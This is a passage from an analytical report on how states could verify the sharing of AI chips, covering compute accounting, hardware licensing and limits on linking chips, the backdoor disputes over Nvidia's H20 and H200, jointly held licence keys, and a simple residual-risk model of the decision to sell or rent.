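Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm four things: that the operator described its declared work truthfully, that this work followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large jobs, and that the operator has no hidden chips. A cheater will exploit whichever one the inspectors check least well, so excellent tests on the declared work are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared work.

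Known chips can supply only a limited number of chip-hours, so inspectors can estimate the most undeclared work they could have done. If a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their time over a year, the other 5 per cent comes to 4.38 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for about 6.2 × 10^24 operations, or 30 per cent of the estimated total used to train GPT-4. The operator could not have secretly trained a model on GPT-4's scale with these chips, though it could have trained many smaller ones.

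### People who can explain the records

Some questions may need human judgement, because a person can notice that records make no sense or follow up a suspicion that the designers of an automatic test never considered. But Harack and colleagues observe that an inspector's memory cannot be erased afterwards.

Harack and colleagues suggest letting human assessors see selected records inside the neutral data centre and answer each question only with yes or no. The assessors might then have to accept a ban of several years on working for governments or major AI companies. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. In milder precedents, Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine confidential source code under tight physical controls.

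Baker and colleagues rely more on the operator's own staff. They propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with employees, and continued use of national intelligence. States could do all three with little new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training run on thousands of chips probably involves many engineers, any of whom might talk, but a small project might involve only two or three.

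### Hardware that restricts use

The most intrusive approach is to build the restrictions into the hardware. A restricted chip runs at full speed only with a digital licence, which is issued remotely and expires after a set time. To renew it, the chip signs a new challenge with its secret key, so the owner cannot collect years of licences in advance. Harack and colleagues suggest that a late renewal could trigger an inspection, although chips break down often enough that many late renewals would be innocent.

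Intel has sold processors whose full capabilities require a licence, so this kind of licensing has a commercial precedent. For AI chips under export control, it is still a proposal, as in Representative Foster's planned bill.

A licence by itself controls whether a chip runs, not what it runs. The issuer would still need the records described above, or some other evidence, to decide whether to renew it. If the sending state issues the licences, the receiving state has to worry that its chips could be switched off. Harack and colleagues describe an alternative in which several parties hold parts of the signing key and must jointly approve each licence. If the rules require unanimous approval, any one party can block a licence.

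A simpler restriction would limit how many chips can work together. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link would hinder training across groups, because chips training a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. It would still let a group run a chatbot, which only has to receive and send text.

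Training a model over a network link requires sending far more data than exchanging text with it. For a trillion-parameter model, one full set of corrections is as large as the model itself, about two terabytes, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. A link that carries 10 megabytes per second could send about ten million characters of text every second, but it would take more than two days to send one set of corrections.

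Scher and Thiergart think this limit needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would have to visit the site and keep monitoring it, because an operator could otherwise add a faster cable. Newer training methods are a more serious threat because they compress the corrections or exchange them less often. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, the link would have to be much slower, and might eventually be too slow for legitimate work with images or video.

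A more flexible design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Building new features into the chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and replace the old ones.

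### A training run, a military user and a biology task

These checks differ greatly in what they can catch. The table shows how well each would probably work against three uses that a sending state might want to prevent.

| Check | Large training run | Military user running an existing model | Small biological design task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose against business | Catches only a poor cover story | Misses a front company | Misses a genuine laboratory |
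| Counting operations | Catches it if providers combine their totals | Misses it | Misses it |
| Signed records and tests | Should catch it if the technology proves secure | Catches it only if a test can recognise military work | Catches it only if the records are nearly complete |
| Limits on linking chips | Slows it severely | No effect | No effect |

The training run is the easiest use to detect because of its size. In the earlier example, a Chinese company rents 750 H100s from each of 16 providers. Over 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, each provider would report about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, similar to the total for any other large customer. The 16 totals add up to 4.1 × 10^25, about twice the estimate for GPT-4. A system that combined them would flag the company, provided that someone could connect all the names it used to rent the chips.

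A military user could run an existing model with a trillion parameters, without training anything, on four servers containing 32 H100s in total. At 40 per cent utilisation, which is generous for this kind of work, the servers would do about 10^23 operations in 90 days. By a common rule of thumb, such a model needs two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so the servers could process about 50 billion tokens. That is enough for 5,000 staff to use 100,000 tokens each per day, yet it takes only about 4 per cent of the operations used by the customer with 758 chips.

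Only the content of the work could show that this user is military, and even that may be ambiguous, because an army planning fuel deliveries asks much the same questions as a haulage company. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule against specialised military models could restrict the use of weapons data, but they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Unless the user's questions mention weapons or military units, checking who the customer is will probably be more useful than testing what it computes.

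The biological task is harder still. Suppose a team uses one server with eight H100s for a week to design a dangerous protein. At 40 per cent utilisation, the server would perform about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/1,200 of the total for the customer with 758 chips. The unexplained 5 per cent in the 10,000-chip data centre would be enough for more than 3,000 such projects. The 2023 American executive order addressed part of this problem by setting a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the server in this example would need about a year to reach it.

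Lowering the threshold far enough to catch one server would also catch vast numbers of university laboratories and small companies. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. This limit protects privacy and makes checking affordable, but it leaves out the biological task, the military user and even the customer with 758 chips.

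Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, may need so little computing power that a determined group could obtain it in its own country or from smugglers. The best consumer graphics chips are also nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Avellar and Grunewald therefore regard checks on use as one part of a wider strategy, not as the main defence against such groups.

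Baker and colleagues see a possible partial solution for dangerous unreleased models. The developer could encrypt the model so that it runs only on chips with built-in monitoring, which could let inspectors know about every use, however small. This would require chips that resist attack much better than today's, and it could not control models that people can already download.

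## What the receiving state needs to verify

The receiving state also takes risks. It may pay billions of dollars for chips whose inner workings it cannot inspect, and its banks, hospitals or army may come to depend on them. It may therefore want four assurances, which require very different kinds of evidence.

| Assurance | What the receiver wants to know | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
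|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The agreed number and type of chips arrive | Nearly everything | The sender's total output, unless both sides can read the same registry |
| Integrity | Nobody has tampered with the chips | Seals, serial numbers and firmware | The circuits inside |
| Control | The sender cannot spy through the chips or shut them off | Network traffic and any published code | That no hidden function exists |
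| Continuity | Supply, repairs and access will go on | Its own stock of spares | Almost everything else |

### Counting and testing the chips

Delivery is the easiest thing to confirm. The receiver can count the chips, check their serial numbers against the contract, and run test programs on them. The tests would immediately detect an H100 relabelled as an H200, because the H100 has less memory.

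A deal for a share of production is harder to check. If the sender promises 10 per cent of its output and delivers 50,000 chips, the receiver can count those chips, but it also has to know whether the factories made 500,000 or 800,000. A chip registry open to both sides could settle this, and it can be simple if inspectors update it only on occasional visits. One low-tech option that Harack and colleagues mention is to glue glitter to each chip and photograph the random pattern, which is very hard to copy.

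A state that rents computing power receives no chips to count, but it can time its own programs to check whether it gets the speed it pays for. Harack and colleagues suggest that the provider also supply several separate streams of evidence from its hardware to show that nobody has altered the machines or copied the state's data.

### Why nobody can fully inspect a finished chip

A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory can photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next, but even this might not reveal the whole design. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding nothing wrong with one chip is only weak evidence about another.

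Sampling helps only against widespread tampering. If someone has altered 1 per cent of a shipment of 10,000 chips, the receiver would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. If only one chip has been altered, that number rises to 9,500. One altered chip can matter because, inside a trusted group, it may expose the whole group's data.

Attestation covers a chip's firmware but not its circuits. A signed report can show that the chip runs the firmware its manufacturer approved, but that does little to reassure a receiver that distrusts the manufacturer. The manufacturer also installed the secret key that signs the report. A receiver could ask for a second key, created at delivery in front of both sides' inspectors. It could then confirm a year later that the chip is the one it accepted, but it still wouldn't know what else the chip can do.

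Independent laboratories face the same limit, and it matters who appoints them. H200s bound for China must be tested for performance and security, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). But the tests take place in the United States under American rules, so they reassure Washington more than Beijing. A wary buyer might even see the stop in the United States as another chance for someone to tamper with the chips.

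The receiver's experts could watch the chips being designed and manufactured, which would be a thorough check. Harack and colleagues doubt that this is politically feasible, because firms such as Nvidia and TSMC would expose their most valuable secrets. Both sides could instead build simpler devices, using older chips that people can inspect with a microscope, and place them around the AI chips. These devices could control what enters and leaves, so nobody would have to trust the AI chips.

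### China's questions about the H20

The best-known dispute over hidden access concerns the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", or hidden ways into the chip, and submit supporting documents. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

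According to TRT World (2025), the regulator's statement relied on calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and on American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down was already mature. The statement did not describe any flaw that Chinese engineers had found in an H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) presented this one as a sign of "zero tolerance" and said that a confirmed backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide.

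Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August, argues that a built-in shut-off would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found it could use it. Its main precedent is the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip designed to give the government access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and according to CSIS, European and Asian firms began advertising the privacy of their alternatives.

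Nvidia has a good argument against kill switches, but it can't prove that its chips have none. China had asked the company for that proof, but no documents could have provided it, because nobody can fully inspect the hardware. Nvidia's denial was still some evidence, because the company would lose a great deal if someone later showed it to be false.

Nvidia also distinguished hardwired controls from software that customers choose to install. That distinction became less clear when Nvidia made its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. The software is not known to be able to shut chips off.

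### Beijing's limits on American chips

In January 2026, after the United States had cleared the more powerful H200 for sale to China, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the chip was not allowed into the country. Other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) reports that China also banned a range of foreign cybersecurity software at about the same time.

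The ban was never complete. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that China agreed later that month to import several hundred thousand H200s. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. The chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

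It is uncertain how much of this came from fear of hidden access. Most reports stress Beijing's wish to protect its own chip industry and depend less on American suppliers. *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Chinese ministry told companies it intended to approve purchases of another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, although Reuters could not verify this. Officials would be unlikely to do that if they believed every Nvidia chip had a hidden switch. Security fears and industrial policy both favour Chinese chips, so better proof that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors might have changed Beijing's decisions very little.

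### Pakistan and the nuclear locks

Receiving states had this worry long before AI chips. The United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal by sharing the technology for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a weapon. Pakistan's government feared that the technology might let the Americans stop Pakistan from using its own weapons. Harack and colleagues, who take the case from Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, say that no method available at the time could resolve this doubt.

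Pakistan and the United States both had reason to want better locks on Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan was still wary of the US offer because it could not rule out that a device that blocks unauthorised use might also block authorised use.

The United States did share this kind of technology with the Soviet Union. A state that learns how a lock works can build its own and doesn't have to trust a foreign device. Very few states could do the same with AI chips, so most receivers are closer to Pakistan's position.

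### A switch that protects one side

A feature that lets the sender find or stop a chip makes the transfer safer for the sender and more dangerous for the receiver. The sender would value a shut-off most in a serious crisis, when the receiver might need its chips most. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the receiver puts the chance of a political shut-off at 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in five years is

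1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent.

The receiver might accept a shut-off mechanism for a research cluster but not for a system that runs its power grid. If a third party stole the shut-off key, it could stop the chips, which would harm both sides.

Allies have similar fears. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of American control over the jet through its software, and partly because of rising costs and a wish for autonomy. CSIS also expects chips with built-in enforcement to push some buyers towards other suppliers.

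#### Location reports without a shut-off

One compromise is to let the sender locate a chip but not disable it. If chips go missing, the sender can refuse further sales, but the chips already delivered keep working. TRT World cites security specialists who think location checks need not compromise a chip's integrity or its owner's confidentiality.

The receiver could enforce part of this bargain itself. Harack and colleagues note that ordinary network equipment can restrict a chip's internet access to the location check alone. A suspicious receiver might worry that a hidden function would make the chip stop working when the check sends one particular "random" number. To guard against this, the receiver's gateway could scramble each number with a second random number before passing it to the chip, then send the second number back with the chip's reply so that the sender could still check the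 signature.

This would make a remote command much harder to deliver, but it could not rule out a timer inside the chip. A chip's location may also be sensitive, particularly for an army. Harack and colleagues suggest less precise location checks, or a system in which a state publicly takes responsibility for a chip and accepts inspections without revealing where the chip is normally kept.

The receiving state also has to consider what the sender may demand later. According to CSIS, the original Chip Security Act would have required location checks first and a study of further features, including ways to slow chips down. The government could then have made those features compulsory within two years.

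#### Jointly held keys

If the sender insists on being able to stop the chips, the two sides could share control of the licences that keep them running. Suppose the sender, the receiver and three other states each hold part of the signing key. If a licence needs *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. If all five must sign, the sender can stop the chips alone. If any three signatures are enough, the sender needs two others to refuse with it, and the receiver needs two others to sign with it to keep its chips running.

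Control over licences then depends almost entirely on which other three states are chosen. If two are close allies of the sender, the receiver has gained little, and if two are friends of the receiver, the sender may never be able to withhold a licence. Under a unanimity rule, destroying the key at any one site would also end all future licences, as Harack and colleagues point out.

Another proposal is a system that the receiver runs openly enough for the sender to watch. The sender would see any abuse but could not shut down the chips. In a more speculative version, each side could reduce the other's computing power by a small percentage, so a minor breach need not lead to a total shutdown. All these arrangements assume that the chip responds only to the agreed key, and the receiver can't confirm that by inspecting the chip.

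#### Open firmware

The manufacturer could also publish the firmware's source code. The receiver's engineers would read it, compile it themselves and check that each chip attests to running exactly that compiled program. They would have a fair chance of finding any shut-off command in the code.

Firmware updates are the weak point. The manufacturer can add a shut-off later if it alone approves updates, and the receiver can remove the location check if it can install any firmware it likes. Requiring both signatures solves this, but either side could then block an urgent security repair. Reading open code also doesn't show the receiver whether the chip has circuits that might ignore it.

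A location check behind the receiver's own gateway seems the most practical of these designs, because it exposes the receiver least and needs the least new technology. The sender would have to give up any means of stopping chips it has already delivered.

### Supply that others can stop

A receiving state cannot confirm by inspection that deliveries or rented access will continue, because that depends on political commitment. The events of 2026 gave receiving states several reasons to doubt that commitment.

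The seller can change its mind as easily as the government can. In July, *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had more than halved its list of approved Asian customers. In November, Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). After the American rule on remote access, some chip sellers went beyond the law and told cloud companies to drop Chinese customers altogether, according to *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh). Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China that month, although it had American permission to sell them, and gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (The Straits Times).

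A receiver can prepare for losing access to repairs more easily than for losing access to new chips. An owner of 10,000 chips would need about 225 spares for five years if it had to replace 0.45 per cent of its chips a year, the rate at the American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Older chips might fail more often, but the owner could afford even several times as many spares. It could not stockpile future software updates or newer chip models. A renter can't stockpile anything, because its access ends when the provider closes the account.

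### The case for national control

For the Chinese government, these risks are a reason to make and control chips at home. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that after the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to protect "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". CSIS says Beijing had used earlier American controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads.

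Chinese companies have been less willing to wait for domestic chips. According to LexisNexis, they had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, while their government was still deciding whether to let any in. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Martin Lau, the president of the technology company Tencent, as saying that the American limits on renting abroad set "everyone back in China". A receiving state can therefore be divided between officials who value independence and companies that have to work with slower or fewer chips in the meantime.

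Poorer countries have a different version of the argument. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025), written by researchers rather than government representatives, says that these countries want control over AI for their own development and a say in how they use it. It warns that "sharing" may become another form of dependency. As a precedent, it cites global health, where countries that supply genetic material for research have usually not received the resulting products, despite several international agreements.

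Wiaterek and Snoeij would like such countries to bargain for more than access. They give the example of India, which might demand the means to build advanced systems locally because it is such a large market for American AI companies. Smaller countries have less to bargain with and might do better in regional alliances.

For most receiving states, national control could only mean owning foreign chips in a domestic data centre. Owning is better than renting because chips without a shut-off keep running after the supplier withdraws. But the owner would still need to buy the next generation of chips from a foreign supplier.

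## Why tolerance for misuse limits sharing

Harack and colleagues think the main limit on sharing AI chips is the sending state's willingness to part with them. In their survey of possible AI agreements, they ask whether states could verify each one if they adopted it today. For sharing AI chips, their answer is "Yes, with political limitations", and they explain in a footnote that the sending state must consider the risk of misuse tolerable.

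Harack and colleagues give the same answer on chip sharing for five years from now, even assuming serious work on verification in the meantime, although their answer on rules about what data centres compute changes from "No" to "Yes". They expect new privacy-preserving checks to help only marginally, and misuse after the transfer to remain "the crucial factor". They give joint projects an unqualified "Yes", because the members of an international institution can usually see enough of its work to know what it does with their contributions.

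Harack and colleagues also write that the main limit on transfers is the receiver's ability to show that it won't use the resources against the sender's interests. A receiver that cannot show this has failed a verification test, so the limit is not purely political. The claim that the limit is political is more convincing about where chips are, which inspectors can check fairly well, than about what people do with them.

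### The argument

The reasoning behind the claim has four premises:

1. AI chips serve many purposes, so a sender cannot share only the harmless ones.
2. Verification makes misuse less likely but does not rule it out.
3. A sender cannot reliably recall chips it has delivered.
4. The sender bears part of the harm from misuse, and it is free to refuse.

If all four are true, a sender will share chips only when it can accept the risk that remains after every available check.

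The limits of the checks on use already support the first premise. On the second, Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their ten checks rely to some degree on material that the exporter or the chips' owner supplies and could falsify. They think every check can be evaded, but that each makes cheating harder, and that combining several makes it harder still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is harsher about American export controls, which rest on the assumption that someone can verify how a buyer uses its chips, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power, yet provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since addressed rental, but it depends on sellers asking questions and getting honest answers.

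The third premise holds even if the sender posts its own guards. Harack and colleagues compare a site guarded this way to an embassy, which a foreign state defends but the host could still seize by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments for anyone caught with unauthorised chips, but none of these penalties stops a chip that is already running. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that AI chips typically last only a few years. Mistakenly selling chips therefore does less lasting damage than mistakenly selling the machines that make them.

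Under the fourth premise, the sender bears only part of the harm from misuse, and other people bear the rest. A receiver might use its chips to spy on its own citizens or threaten a neighbour, and the sender might not care much. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that harm from misused AI could cross borders and hit poorer countries hardest, since they have less money to protect themselves. Those countries have no say in how much misuse the sender tolerates.

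### A simple model

A short formula makes the argument easier to examine. Let *a* be the chance that someone attempts a serious misuse of the transferred computing power, *d* the chance that the sender detects the attempt, and *L* the sender's loss if nothing stops the misuse. The recoverability of the transfer, *r*, is the share of that loss the sender can still prevent after detecting the attempt.

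An undetected attempt costs the sender *L*, and a detected one costs (1 − *r*)*L*. The residual risk, meaning the expected loss that remains despite the checks, is therefore

a[(1 − d)L + d(1 − r)L] = a(1 − dr)L.

The sender agrees to the transfer if its benefit, *B*, is at least this large. *B* includes more than revenue. Dennis and colleagues mention stronger partnerships, a larger market share for the sender's companies and wider acceptance of international safety standards.

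The numbers that follow are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real transfer. Suppose that *a* = 0.3, *d* = 0.9, *L* = 100 and *B* = 10. If the sender sells the chips outright, it can do little after it discovers misuse, so let *r* = 0.2. The residual risk is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) × 100 = 24.6,

and the sender refuses. If it rents out the same computing power and can quickly cut off the customer, let *r* = 0.9. The residual risk is then

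0.3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) × 100 = 5.7,

and the sender accepts.

Better inspections alone would not make the sale acceptable. Even if the sender detected every attempt, the residual risk would fall only from 24.6 to 24, because the sender could not stop the loss it detected. In general, perfect detection still leaves a risk of *a*(1 − *r*)*L*, and a sender that cannot tolerate that much will refuse, however good its inspectors are. For the rental, perfect detection would nearly halve the risk, from 5.7 to 3.

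Verification could still make the sale acceptable to the sender by deterring misuse. If the receiver expects the sender to catch misuse, and *a* falls to 0.1 as a result, the sale leaves a risk of 8.2 and the sender accepts. The sender would accept any value of *a* up to about 0.12.

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will probably not stop a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He returned to the subject in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called that the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

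The model can show how large a penalty would deter misuse. Suppose that misuse is worth 50 to the receiver, that detection removes the same share *r* of this gain as of the sender's loss, and that the sender can also impose a penalty *P*. Misuse stops being worthwhile once *dP* is greater than (1 − *dr*) × 50. The penalty has to exceed about 46 for the sale, which is nearly the whole value of the misuse, but only about 11 for the rental. A receiver might well lose 11 from a ban on future purchases, but it would lose 46 only if it planned to buy a lot more.

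The formula simplifies a great deal. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 also gives a residual risk of 8.2 for the sale, but many governments that would accept that risk from a moderate loss would refuse it from a catastrophic one. The formula also treats *d* as a fixed number, but a clever receiver would choose whichever misuse the sender was least likely to notice.

The assumed detection rate of 0.9 is also generous. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate used a rate of only about 0.25 for diversion. Misuse of rented chips may be easier or harder to detect than smuggling, but with *d* = 0.25 the sale leaves 28.5, the rental leaves about 23, and the sender refuses both. Poor detection is therefore a limit today alongside political tolerance, and it can block even a transfer that the sender could easily cut off.

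### What a sender can still prevent

Recoverability depends heavily on how soon the sender notices the misuse. Suppose a customer rents chips for a year and does harm at a steady rate. A sender that cuts off the customer after one month prevents eleven-twelfths of the harm, so *r* is about 0.92. If the sender takes six months, *r* falls to 0.5 and the residual risk rises to 16.5, which is too much for a sender with *B* = 10.

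Dennis and colleagues observe that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed. However, the provider cannot take back what a customer has already made with that access. If a customer spends 100 days training a model and downloads the finished file on the last day, closing its account a week later prevents very little. The ability to cut off a customer is therefore more useful against a continuing activity, such as an army running a planning service, than against a training run.

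The sender also has to be willing to cut the customer off. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes the argument that the United States can cut China off only once. If it does so too early, it loses leverage for later and gives China another reason to build its own chips. China could also retaliate. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries, and China responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though American tariffs were also a cause. China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American defence companies depend.

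Fear of retaliation lowers recoverability (*r*) even when the technology works perfectly. Suppose there is only a 60 per cent chance that the sender would act on what it found. The rental's *r* then drops from 0.9 to 0.54, its residual risk rises to about 15, and the sender would do better to refuse the rental.

### From outright sale to model access

The table applies the formula to five ways of sharing computing power. Every row uses *a* = 0.3, *d* = 0.9 and *L* = 100, and the values of *r* are again only illustrative.

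| Arrangement | What the sender can do after detecting misuse | Assumed *r* | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Stop future deliveries and support | 0.2 | 24.6 |
| Sale on condition that the chips have built-in limits | Also slow the chips down, if the limits hold | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Rental from a third country | Press the operator or its government to act | 0.6 | 13.8 |
| Rental from the sending state | Order a company under its own law to close the account | 0.9 | 5.7 |
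| Access to a finished model only | Close the account or restrict what the model will do | 0.95 | 4.4 |

With *B* = 10, the sender needs an *r* of at least about 0.74, so it accepts only the last two arrangements. The order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers, but the order could change if the chance of detection differed between rows.

Renting out chips at home makes detection possible but does not ensure it. Tan notes that American law lets the government collect intelligence from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. The companies can technically monitor what their customers run but generally say they don't. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) describes a "glaring gap" in the oversight of cloud operations that matter to national security. If the home rental's chance of detection is 0.5 instead of 0.9, its residual risk rises from 5.7 to 16.5, the same as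 for the conditional sale in the table.

Customers who want to avoid attention can rent computing power in other countries. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because they know the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new computing power under contracts of five to seven years. An Indonesian operator could lose years of income by dropping such a customer, so its government might resist an American request to cut the customer off.

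Giving customers access to a finished model is safest for the sender. The customer cannot train a new model on the sender's machines, which probably lowers *L* as well. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could also limit how far customers may modify a model's behaviour. None of this applies if the sender hands over the model file itself.

Receivers tend to prefer arrangements that give them more control. According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many countries now insist on full operational control of the cloud services they use, and some want majority local ownership. They are trying to remove the foreign control that makes renting out computing power tolerable to a wary sender. Rivals may therefore find no arrangement that suits both sides, though states that trust each other probably can.

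### Chips with built-in limits

One objection to the tolerance claim is that better hardware could make the third premise false. If a sender could reliably slow down or disable a chip after selling it, a sale would be nearly as recoverable as a rental.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a way to encourage such hardware. It responded to the rescinded January 2025 rule. In many countries, that rule let each company import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would have cut this limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, but kept the higher limit for chips with certified security features. To qualify, a chip would need a location check, a way to make it much less useful for prohibited work, or both, along with protection against tampering. Manufacturers would have to prove that the features worked.

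This could change the decision for many friendly or neutral buyers. But Burga would not use it to permit sales to China or Russia, because a determined state might bypass any such feature. In the model, suppose a working lock gives *r* = 0.9 and a broken one gives *r* = 0.2. To reach the required 0.74, the sender must be about 77 per cent sure that the lock will hold against the receiver's best laboratories. Nobody has tested these locks well enough to justify that confidence.

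Recoverability also depends on who controls the system that issues the chips' licences. Harack and colleagues point out that a receiver that controls it can leave the agreement and keep all its chips working, so the sender is no better off than if it had sold them outright. If the sender controls the system, recoverability is much higher, but the receiver fears a shut-off much more.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

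Refusing a sale does not reduce the risk to zero if the buyer can get chips from someone else. The sender should therefore count only the extra risk that its own sale creates. Let *s* be the share of the potential harm that the buyer could do anyway with other suppliers' chips, and assume the sender could neither detect nor stop that harm. The extra risk from selling is

a(1 − dr)L − asL.

With *s* = 0.5, the sale adds only 24.6 − 15 = 9.6 to the risk, and the sender should accept it. Refusing also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Burga warns that broad bans encourage foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid American parts. Tan adds that countries in Southeast Asia, where the market for data-centre space is growing unusually fast, might also abandon American technical standards if they turned away from American chips.

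This seems to be the strongest objection to refusing sales, but its force depends on how good the alternatives are. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that 100 of 103 models created by Chinese developers in one year were trained on American hardware. In May 2026 Tan still described a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. These facts suggest that *s* was well below 0.5 for a buyer outside China that wanted thousands of advanced chips. *s* is probably rising, since Huawei's shipments within China nearly doubled in a year.

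A sender can try to keep *s* low. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should restrict exports of chip-making machines to keep supply concentrated, which makes new chips easier to track and leaves fewer factories to monitor. But such controls only delay competitors. If other suppliers catch up, a sender may have to choose between selling chips under its own conditions and leaving the sale to a supplier that imposes none.

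### Harmful uses that need few chips

Critics can fairly say that refusing to sell 10,000 chips does nothing about a dangerous biological design task that runs on eight.

In the model, that harm has an *s* close to 1, so it should not affect the decision. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of loss come from uses that need very few chips. The sale then puts only the other 60 at risk, and the residual risk is 14.8, so the sender still refuses if *B* = 10. The objection shows that senders may exaggerate what a refusal achieves, but they still have reason to refuse.

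Informed people also disagree widely about how large *L* is. Dennis and colleagues accept that AI may help states or criminals develop biological weapons, but call the likelihood "contentious". On cyber risk, Harack and colleagues observe that a security professional and a criminal can ask a model the same question, so the model may be unable to distinguish between them. The net harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool, and a sender cannot determine which by inspecting a data centre.

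The 2026 dispute over remote access depended partly on the same uncertainty. Supporters of tighter rules said adversaries were renting the same kind of chips that the Pentagon used for work on automated targeting. Tan suggests that the United States had probably held back earlier because it judged that rental was not yet an imminent threat. Both sides could cite INF Tech, whose 2,300 chips were, according to Tan, enough to adapt an advanced model to a new purpose but far too few to train one. This would look like a serious risk to someone who fears a model adapted for hacking or biology, but almost no risk to someone who worries only about new frontier models.

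*L* can also grow after delivery. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that better algorithms will greatly increase what a given number of chips can do. A sender that judges a sale by 2026 models may be wrong about what the same chips could do in 2029, when many could still be working.

### When competition counts as misuse

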